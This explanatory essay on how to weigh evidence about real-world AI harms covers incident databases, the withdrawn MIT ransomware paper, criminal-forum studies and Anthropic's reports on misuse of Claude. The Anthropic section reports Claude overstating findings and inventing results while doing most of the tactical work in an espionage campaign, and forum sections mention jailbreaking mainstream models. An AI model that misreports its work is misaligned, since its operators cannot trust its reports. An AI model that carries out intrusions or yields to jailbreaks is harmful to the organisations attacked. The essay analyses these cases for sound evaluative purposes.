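# Which evidence sources to trust when estimating real-world AI harms

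## How a harm becomes a piece of evidence

AI harms are the injuries, losses and violations of rights that follow from the development, use or malfunction of AI systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition, which covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition applies to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, a cloned voice in a telephone scam, and a credit model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes.

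No public body counts AI harms the way governments count deaths or road accidents, and legal duties to report them are narrow. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found AI-specific reporting rules in only three places as of May 2026: the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. The EU's AI Act covers more, but companies report to regulators, who have no mandate to publish what they receive. An insurer, forecaster or ministry that wants a figure has to assemble it from documents written for other purposes.

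### Who publishes, and why

Agency assessments are published judgements by national security or cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Their analysts can use intercepted communications, tips from foreign services and confidential briefings from victims. They can rarely publish this evidence without revealing how they collect intelligence, so readers see only the conclusion. An agency faces an inquiry if it fails to warn of an attack, but people stop listening if it keeps raising false alarms.

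In a vendor threat report, a company that sells AI models or security products describes misuse it found in its own logs or among its customers. A model developer can read the prompts a scammer typed, which is more direct evidence than any outsider has. It cannot see what the scammer does off the platform, including on a rival's model or one downloaded and run privately. Publishing shows customers and regulators that the company monitors misuse, but also that criminals find its product useful.

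Security companies have a plainer motive, and some of its effect has been measured, though before the AI boom. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of public reporting on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, treats these companies' reports mainly as marketing. It predicted that they would publish a case if it had a novel technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Of 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, meaning charities, journalists and dissidents, who buy little security software. Only 22 made such attacks their main subject. These low figures prove little on their own, because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society, but a comparison was possible for the Russian hacking group APT28. Citizen Lab, a university research unit, had found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, just behind governments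 at 24%. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Independent researchers lean towards civil society, as the study acknowledges, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The same selection probably favours AI cases today, since a criminal's use of a chatbot is the sort of novelty that gets a case published.

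Counts from AI developers have two further weaknesses: they rise when a company spends more on detection, and the criteria for inclusion may change between reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems, lists both as problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures.

Complaint and hotline counts record how many reports victims or companies file with an official or charitable body, such as a police fraud desk or a child-protection hotline. They include people whom no journalist would write about. But a victim has to notice the harm, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the trouble, and people often have to guess whether AI was involved. The same event can also be reported more than once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions possible duplicates among the notices that online platforms receive under the EU's Digital Services Act.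 The body that receives the reports has little incentive to reduce a total that supports its case for funding.

Academics carry out field studies, which measure behaviour or harm in the world rather than testing a model in a laboratory. They choose whom to sample, so they can look for harm that nobody has reported and include people unaffected by AI as a comparison. But collecting the data, analysing it and getting it through review can take years. Striking results also help an academic's career more than dull ones.

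Incident databases are public catalogues of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found two that tried to cover all publicly known AI harms, and both relied on members of the public sending in media reports. Their editors have nothing to sell, but the reports they receive depend on what newsrooms choose to cover. Aviation gives an idea of how much that can matter, because official records there count accidents independently of the news. According to research by van der Meer and colleagues, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. A count of headlines could therefore have risen over those two decades even though flying was becoming safer.

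### Five stages

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into an incident database as a funnel. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database's editors must then pick up the report and find that it fits their definition. Combining the editors' two steps gives five stages: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. Other kinds of source have no such editors, but the first four stages still apply to them.

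Harm is easiest to detect when it is sudden. An applicant refused credit by a biased model sees only that refusal, not the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, names dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble as harms that rarely produce a single reportable event. None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account, and all of them were reported through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

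At the attribution stage, errors run both ways. A person who loses money to a fluent phishing email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, and another may blame a model for something a human did. If N is the true number of harms, p the share that passes every stage, and F the number of entries that do not belong, then the recorded count is

R = pN + F

The funnel describes p. It has no bearing on F, and a source can have a low p and a high F at once.

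Whether a harm is recorded depends on who holds the data. Public databases usually lack an AI agent's activity logs and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting, because developers and deployers consider them sensitive. Ezell and colleagues argue that without this material, investigators struggle to establish why an incident happened. The lender in the credit example has every score, but if it replaces the model before anyone asks, the pattern may never be identified.

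At the disclosure stage, people who know about a harm decide whether to report it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in British Columbia, human reviewers examined it, and the company shut it down. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not told the police because they had seen no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for doing so. According to the dates in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge more than seven months after the ban. The company had detected, attributed and recorded a warning sign, but nobody outside it knew. Detection had also partly failed, because OpenAI found a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

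Fear of blame also discourages individuals from reporting incidents. Pilots operating in Greece told interviewers that stigma and worry about their careers kept them from reporting, according to Kioulepoglou and colleagues, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*.

Companies that file with the US securities regulator must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would care about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted AI incidents and the warnings in company filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned of the type of harm that occurred. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, half belonged to a type that the company never disclosed. The filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of "social system harms",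 which include damage to the information ecosystem and to democratic processes.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention the risk of this type of harm in either filing. The result depends partly on how narrow the categories are, but even if any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, 26% of the incidents would remain without one. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Since the sample came from public databases, it contains only harms that somebody else had already made public.

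Capture, finally, favours what the editors' feeds contain, which is mostly English-language news about discrete events.

Modest losses at each stage compound into a large overall loss. The figures below are invented. Each one is the share of harms that pass a stage, out of those that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Viral chatbot failure | Biased credit score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
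| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| All five, multiplied | 0.554 | 0.012 | 46 |

About 55% of the chatbot failures reach the database, compared with about 1.2% of the biased credit scores, so the ratio of chatbot failures to biased credit scores is about 46 times too high in the database. The two rates differ by no more than a factor of four at any single stage. If the database held 55 chatbot failures and 12 biased credit scores, a reader would think chatbot failures were nearly five times as common, when about 100 chatbot failures and 1,000 biased credit scores had actually occurred.

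Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for AI incidents, but they hold that the biases compound multiplicatively, and their examples of likely and unlikely entries resemble the two in the table. Public health researchers have measured a comparable chain. Only about 22% of foodborne illnesses in the United States lead the patient to seek care, and fewer than 5% lead to a laboratory specimen, according to *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*, a review of food safety. At 5%, even a perfect count of specimens would have to be multiplied by 20 to estimate the number of illnesses. The estimates in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* use such multipliers, with a separate set for each pathogen, but AI monitoring has nothing similar.

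The error in the table is selection bias, which occurs because some harms are more likely than others to enter a source. Collecting more entries in the same way would not reduce the bias, but it would make the data look more convincing.

Disclosure lag, the time between a harm and its publication by a source, also distorts counts. A shocking chatbot reply can be public within hours, while a discrimination claim may take years to reach a court. Even in aviation, which has investigators and treaties, reporting is slow or incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a working paper in which only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. The lag makes recent periods look safer than they were. If only half of a year's harms become public within twelve months, a steady problem will seem to have halved in the latest year.

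A count also needs a denominator, which is the amount of use or exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate in one case study that injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles grew by about 85% while exposure roughly doubled, so harm per unit of exposure fell by 7 or 8%. A hospital planning beds needs the total, while a regulator judging the cars needs the rate. For most AI products, only the company knows how much people use them.

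### Holding back and warning early

Conservatism is a source's habit of staying silent or understating until it has high confidence. The opposite habit is precautionary warning. Either can be reasonable, as a little decision theory makes clear. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, M the cost to the publisher of missing a real one, and F the cost of a false alarm. Warning pays when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

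p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real harm would hurt a publisher nine times as much as raising a false alarm, it should issue a warning once it is 10% confident that the harm is real. A publisher in the opposite position should wait until it is 90% confident. When the same evidence points to a probability of 50%, the first publisher issues a warning and the second publishes nothing, though neither is wrong about the facts. These thresholds are based on the consequences for the publisher, and a false alarm may affect the public quite differently.

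The threshold also moves in response to past errors. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Agencies criticized this way lower their threshold after a miss and raise it after a false alarm. Each change reduces one kind of error but increases the other, without making analysts any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

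Intelligence agencies seem to lean towards caution by default, at least in forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that Canadian analysts were underconfident, in that events they called likely happened more often than their stated odds implied. The effect was stronger for forecasts that mattered more to policy-makers, which an article about the research in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, attributes to pressure to get important calls right. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suspect that training makes the underconfidence worse, because it warns analysts about overconfidence and hardly mentions underconfidence. However, these forecasts were about world affairs. A public bulletin about AI-assisted crime has a different audience and different consequences, and its writers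 may well lean towards alarm.

Companies also change their criteria for reporting harms. In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for going to the police more flexible, and that under the new ones it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That may be the right policy, but referrals could rise sharply even if the number of people discussing violence with ChatGPT stays the same. A surge in referrals in 2026 would be partly due to the rule change. Security vendors, unlike OpenAI in its earlier reticence, are tempted to play up threats because a frightening report helps sell the remedy.

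### Four questions

Sources often appear to disagree because they address different questions: whether AI could do something harmful, whether anyone used it to do so, whether it made the outcome worse, and how much damage followed.

Laboratory tests answer the first, which concerns capability. A model that writes working malware for a tester has shown that it can, and has harmed nobody. The second concerns AI involvement, the claim that AI played some part in a harmful event. Logs can establish that, and sometimes so can a confession or a forensic trace. It does not follow that AI made the harm possible or more severe. That third question is about uplift, the extra harm that AI made possible compared with what the same people would have done without it:

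uplift = harm with AI − harm without AI

The second term describes something that never happened, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, such as between similar criminals with and without the tool, or between the periods before and after the criminals adopted it. Evidence of damage, the fourth question, comes from police files, insurance claims, hospital records and victims' statements, most of which don't mention AI.

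The harm that involves AI can be much larger than the harm AI adds, or its uplift. Suppose a fraud ring steals $1 million in a year with AI-written messages and would have stolen $900,000 with messages it wrote itself. "AI-related fraud cost $1 million" is correct as a statement of involvement, but it is ten times the uplift, which is $100,000. Uplift can also be negative, if the AI-written messages fool fewer people than the ring's own would have.

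How far to trust a source therefore depends on the question. O'Leary's letter is close to the best possible evidence on when OpenAI closed the account and which threshold its reviewers applied, because the company holds the records and wrote the rule. The letter contains no evidence that ChatGPT helped to plan the Tumbler Ridge attack, or that the attack would have gone differently without ChatGPT. A database entry that lists the shooting as an AI incident does not settle either question. To answer them, an analyst needs the conversations themselves and the police investigation.

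## The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, and what academic field studies can show

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cyber-risk company, released a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper's exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks.

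The 80% figure has almost no value as a measurement of AI involvement, and a reader can work out most of the reasons from the paper's tables. It looked credible because it came from a famous university, drew on thousands of real attacks and was given to two decimal places.

### Counting groups instead of attacks

Siegel and colleagues listed eight ransomware groups as AI users, led by LockBit (815 attacks), RansomHub (548) and Akira (314). The eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272, the total counted as AI-driven, so the count included every attack by a listed group, whether or not that attack involved AI.

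In an invented example, four groups carry out 500, 300, 120 and 80 attacks in a year, 1,000 in total. Investigators find that the largest group used a chatbot to polish its ransom notes in three attacks, and that the second largest used one to translate phishing emails in two. They find no AI use by the other two groups. AI was therefore used in 5 of the 1,000 attacks, or 0.5%. But if every attack by a group that used AI is counted, the figure rises to 800, or 80%.

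The error gets worse as groups get bigger. If every attack has the same independent chance q of involving AI, the chance that a group with n attacks used AI at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.5%, a group with 80 attacks has a 33% chance of getting the label, and a group with 500 attacks has a 92% chance. Big groups will almost always qualify even if they rarely use AI, and they commit most of the attacks. Many of them also rent their software to outside crews, so one crew's use of a chatbot can result in the label being applied to hundreds of attacks by crews that had no part in it.

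The denominator is odd too. The 2,811 attacks are the sum of the 2024 column in a table of ten groups, not all the ransomware attacks on record. The 80.83% is therefore the share of those attacks committed by eight of the ten groups. The other 539 attacks belong to Play and Medusa, which are also under the table's "AI associated" heading, though neither is on the list of AI users. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues attribute "almost 80%" of all ransomware attacks to the ten groups. If that is right, the eight listed groups committed about 65% of all attacks, and that figure counts their attacks whether or not they used AI.

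There is little evidence for the labels. Each of the eight groups has one reference, and only two of the eight references mention AI in their titles. One is a web page warning that Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast that cannot show what Akira did in 2024. The other is a report by the security company Check Point on FunkSec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

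### Objections and withdrawal

The figure spread unchallenged for some months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, a security trade press article, that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". MIT Sloan ran a blog post headed "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a copy of a report in The Register. That headline changed the claim from attacks by groups that use AI to attacks that use AI. Someone who saw the number in the paper, the article and the blog post might have thought that three sources agreed. This is an example of circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm each other but all repeat one original claim.

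That autumn Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to cyber incidents for a living, wrote that the paper labelled nearly every major ransomware group as an AI user "without any evidence", and that from his own monitoring of many of them the labels were wrong. The paper credited Emotet, malware that he said had been defunct for years, with "AI-like features". For several groups it cited reports by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that Beaumont said never mention AI. He also objected that several MIT academics, including the lead author, Michael Siegel, sat on the advisory board of Safe Security, which sold an AI security product, and that the paper did not disclose the connection. The title page does give the two employees' jobs at Safe Security, but the advisory seats are a separate connection.

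Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, criticized how the paper defined AI use. As he read it, a group counted as an AI user if it was known to use AI for anything, and the paper never explained how this was known. The paper even lists WannaCry, which came five years before ChatGPT, as an example of an "AI-powered" attack.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's own evidence that companies investigating break-ins keep finding the same entry methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. This is better evidence than a list of groups because the investigators look at individual attacks. But it only covers how attackers got in. Someone who enters with a stolen password can still use a chatbot to write the ransom note, so the evidence doesn't fully support Beaumont's conclusion that generative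 AI ransomware "is not a thing."

MIT responded by taking the paper off its website and saying that a revised version was being prepared, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. It is unclear whether the revision ever came out. The true share of ransomware attacks involving AI remains unknown, and the withdrawal does not show that it is close to zero.

### What criminals tell each other

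Other academics have studied posts on the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. The posts are dated, and researchers can state which ones they read and how they chose them.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses the archive of Flare Systems, a company that monitors such forums. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers reviewed a summary of each, kept 163, and coded those by hand for attitudes, uses and products. The 163 threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, which ranged from beginners' sites to ones that vet their members.

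Most of the threads the researchers discarded were discussions of pornographic or non-consensual intimate images, discussions of AI for trading cryptocurrency, or bare lists of AI tools. Excluding the first group suits a study of hacking, but it also removes a well-documented harm, so the result doesn't measure criminal AI use in general.

The most common theme, at 24.4% of everything coded, was the misuse of mainstream products such as ChatGPT. About half of that was about jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safety limits. Concerns about AI made up 17.6%, and included doubts about whether it was useful. Forum members complained that AI-written malware was full of mistakes and that criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT were scams. This scepticism is easy to overstate, though, because outright doubt made up only 8.8% of everything coded. Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminals were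 still experimenting out of curiosity in the first half of 2025.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is a far larger study. It used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and messages. A keyword search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two coders analysed 3,203 of them: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, another 300 drawn across topics that a statistical model had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as discussions of AI-assisted coding.

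The language model's picks were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant. But taken alone they were "wholly misleading", because the random samples showed that such discussions were rare and that other uses of AI were far more common. Using the model had introduced selection bias, which the researchers caught only because they had random samples to compare. Dupont and colleagues also began with an AI search tool, but they had no random sample, although people made the final selection.

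Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had disrupted hacking up to the end of 2025. Chatbots were of little use to beginners, but saved people who could already program some time on routine code. AI had made the most progress in high-volume, low-profit schemes that had long been automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. The researchers saw almost no discussion of using AI to scale up ransomware, which would be surprising if AI had driven 80% of ransomware attacks in 2024.

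They then added data up to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read a further 575 closely. From January 2026, forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's model, for coding on a mass scale. Most of this was generic programming, and they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a vendor threat report, also describes more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with AI specialists. The two accounts are consistent, but both teams may have been watching the same forums, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

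The most recent of these studies is narrower but more complete. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected the posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities on one forum, Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026. They searched 373,024 items for 32 AI-related terms and found 1,102 matches, or 0.30%. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches. A community about defrauding banks had three, and one about laundering the proceeds had five. At the average rate they would have had about 19 and 33, so their small size does not explain the low counts.

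Mentions of AI also rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 a month to 29.1. Reporting only that increase would leave a very different impression from reporting only the 0.3% share of posts, though both figures are accurate.

Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell why posts on Dread, a semi-public forum, almost never mention using AI to carry out fraud. There may be a real limit to AI's use at that stage, adoption may be delayed, or people may choose not to write about it there. Victims filed more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud with the FBI in 2025, so the lack of posts on Dread is weak evidence that fraudsters do without AI.

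### Silent experts and boastful sellers

Attackers have good reasons to keep a working method private, because rivals could copy it, AI companies could block it and the police could read about it. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied warned each other that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with law enforcement. Hughes and colleagues could see only forums that anyone can join, so they missed invitation-only groups and private conversations. Model developers can sometimes detect these more private attackers through their logs, as Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude show.

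Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals sell whatever works, so if AI had given them a large advantage, tools, guides and paid services built on it should have appeared on the forums. By the end of 2025 the researchers had found no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model. The argument is persuasive for anything a beginner might buy, but less so for the methods of a closed ransomware crew, which may earn more by using them than by selling them.

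Sellers distort the record in the other direction, by exaggerating what they offer. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and some looked unfinished or vanished within months. In a post that Hughes and colleagues reproduce, the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. A count of advertisements would have included their chatbot as a new threat.

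Some of the people posting are security analysts, not criminals. Dupont and colleagues point out that analysts who infiltrate forums have to post regularly to keep their cover, and nobody knows how many messages in the study's sample came from them. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) reports that a conversational AI system called DarkBot also posted in live threads on four forums, including Dread, to draw information out of members. Future counts of posts on those forums may therefore include messages written for research.

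### Delay, borrowed data and money

AI products change within months, and academic publishing is slower. The table shows when each study's data ended and when the study first appeared.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Data end | First released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Attacks, labelled by group | February 2025 | April 2025 | about 2 months |
| Dupont and colleagues | Themes in 163 threads | July 2025 | February 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
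| Hughes and colleagues | Topics and themes in 97,895 threads | December 2025 | March 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | AI terms in 373,024 posts and comments | January 2026 | November 2026 | 9 to 10 months |

MIT withdrew the quickest of the four, and careful work takes longer. The gap in the table understates how old a finding is, because the finding describes the whole period of the data and not just its last day. The midpoint of Dupont and colleagues' data, for example, is April 2025, ten months before their paper came out.

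The study by Hughes and colleagues shows how much can change in that time. It passed peer review and was due to be presented at a workshop in June 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh. By then, the mass adoption of AI coding that they later reported had been under way for five months. A policy-maker who relied on the findings up to December 2025 would have had a good account of that year but a poor one of 2026. Updating the paper was the right remedy, but few academics have much incentive to revise finished work.

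Academics also depend on companies for data. Dupont and colleagues write that even the best-funded university could not build a collection like Flare's. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the search without the company's tools, and one of the three authors, Serge-Olivier Paquette, works there. The tie does limited damage in this case because Dupont and colleagues disclose it on the first page, and because a finding that criminals are mostly still experimenting is of little help to a company that sells intelligence about them. Safe Security, by contrast, stood to benefit from its paper's result.

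Researchers without a commercial partner can have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues declare no competing interest and used a university archive that other academics can license. But they are open critics of AI hype, which might incline them to play down what criminals do with AI. They report that the safety limits built into mainstream models slow criminals down, and this finding deserves some extra weight because it goes against that inclination.

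The main advantage of academic work is that outsiders can find its faults. Siegel and colleagues never explained how they decided that a group used AI, but they published the groups, counts and references, which gave critics enough to discredit the claim. A company that publishes only a percentage gives critics nothing to check. Hughes and colleagues went further and reported that their language model got nearly every detailed label wrong, which is why they discarded those labels.

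The forum studies cannot replace the withdrawn figure because none examined ransomware attacks. Estimating the share of attacks that involve AI would take a random sample of cases from the companies that investigate them, with each case marked as showing signs of AI, showing none, or impossible to tell. If investigators could judge 300 cases and found no sign of AI in any, the true share would probably be below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after n cases with no sign of AI is roughly 3/n. But AI-written text is so hard to recognise that "impossible to tell" could easily be the largest category.

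### Checks for reading a field study

- Find out what the researchers labelled and what they counted. If they labelled groups and counted attacks, the percentage means very little.
- Add up the tables. Ten numbers are enough to show that the 2,811 attacks were not all the ransomware attacks of 2024.
- Open a few of the references behind the labels and search them for "AI".
- Look at what the search terms and exclusions removed, and whether a random sample backs up the selected one.
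- Compare the abstract with the results. Sundriyal and colleagues write in theirs that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals build up knowledge, yet the highest share in any of them is 1.04% of posts and comments.
- Note when the data end, and which AI products have come out since.
- See who supplied the data and the money, and whether the result suits them.
- Ask what the researchers compared AI use with. None of these four studies includes similar criminals working without AI, so none of them measures uplift.

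## Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude, 2025 to 2026

Hackers who never post on a forum may still type instructions into an AI model, and the company that runs the model keeps a log. Anthropic drew on Claude's logs for three publications between November 2025 and September 2026. They cover one spying campaign, 832 banned accounts, and some of the company's most striking recent cases. The later two also show how far Anthropic answered critics of the first.

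### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Over ten days it traced the accounts, banned them, and informed the authorities and some of the organisations affected. It made the campaign public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

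Even the specialist press confused attempted breaches with successful ones. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* states in its first sentence that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported only a handful of successful breaches. If a handful means five, CyberScoop's figure is six times too high.

Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work on its own. The company inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish the calculation, and the result depends heavily on how work is measured. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured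 by time, Claude's share in these examples was between 86% and 99%. Its share of the important decisions would be far lower, because people chose the targets, approved the break-ins and made the final decision on what to steal.

"Tactical" work also excludes the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people had done it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the break-ins took 1,000 hours of work and Claude did 850 of them, or 85%. If people had first spent 600 hours on the framework, Claude would have done 850 of 1,600 hours, or 53% of all the work.

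Neither percentage would measure uplift, because a hacker who runs an ordinary scanning program also leaves most of the work to a machine. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. That is closer to a measure of uplift, but it only estimates the labour saved, and a state that wants to spy on 30 organisations can probably assemble a team of that size.

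Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This caveat deserves more trust than the 80 to 90% figure, since a company has little to gain from telling customers that its product makes things up.

The caveat also weakens the rest of the evidence. Claude may have been wrong about what happened on a victim's network, even though the log records exactly what it wrote. Anyone who reads the log later has the same problem the spies had. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it counted only the intrusions it had "validated", but it did not explain how it validated them. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. The victims' records could show what happened, but no victim has published any.

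### The critics and the defence

Critics most often complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let others check whether the same attacker hit them. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote that defenders could do nothing with the report and already had ways to detect the techniques in it. An offensive security specialist quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said outsiders could verify very little of the report.

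Other companies had done better on this point a month earlier. Volexity, a security company, published indicators with its report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models. Unlike Anthropic, it worked from the attacks themselves, inferring the use of AI from their pace, variety and some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI's report of October 2025 came from an AI developer, like Anthropic's, but made more modest claims. It described attackers using OpenAI's models to build basic malware of low to middling quality.

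Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but had chosen not to release them publicly. This may have protected the recipients, but it did not help readers judge the report, because they never learned whether any recipient had found a match.

Other critics attacked the company's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the report a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did end its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, which it sells. But LeCun's employer also had a stake, since it gave its own models away, and motives on either side aren't evidence of whether the break-ins happened.

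Anthropic's motives are more likely to affect the wording of its reports. Anthropic described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention", but CyberScoop counted at least four points in the report's own diagram where a person checked Claude's output or told Claude to do more work.

The market research firm Forrester gave the best defence of the report in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It concedes that such disclosures are marketing, but argues that the evidence would otherwise not exist, because only the providers of language models can see it. This is true of most attacks, but *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of evidence about AI hacking, mentions two exceptions. Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for Claude Code. Check Point monitored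 another attacker's infrastructure and reconstructed how that person had used AI to develop malware. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check AI involvement themselves if they have an address to start from, but Anthropic's report didn't provide one.

The report is strong evidence that somebody used Claude in a sustained attempt to break into many organisations, because the logs record this directly and the admission is embarrassing for Anthropic. The evidence about who did it is weaker. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, to the choice of targets, and to the attackers' working hours, which were nine to six with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said he could not reveal the rest of the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would pick a closely watched American model over a private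 one, and speculated that they wanted to be seen.

### 832 banned accounts

One campaign, however well documented, cannot show how common such attacks are or what most hackers want from AI. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The shares below come from the resulting 13,873 observations.

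| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare and seldom use it once they are inside a network. This fairly describes the accounts they studied but may not hold for attackers in general. The 832 accounts include only hackers who used Claude, were caught, and left enough detail for the researchers to classify their techniques. Anthropic banned other accounts for hacking in the same period but did not give the total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 832 were most of the banned accounts or a small fraction.

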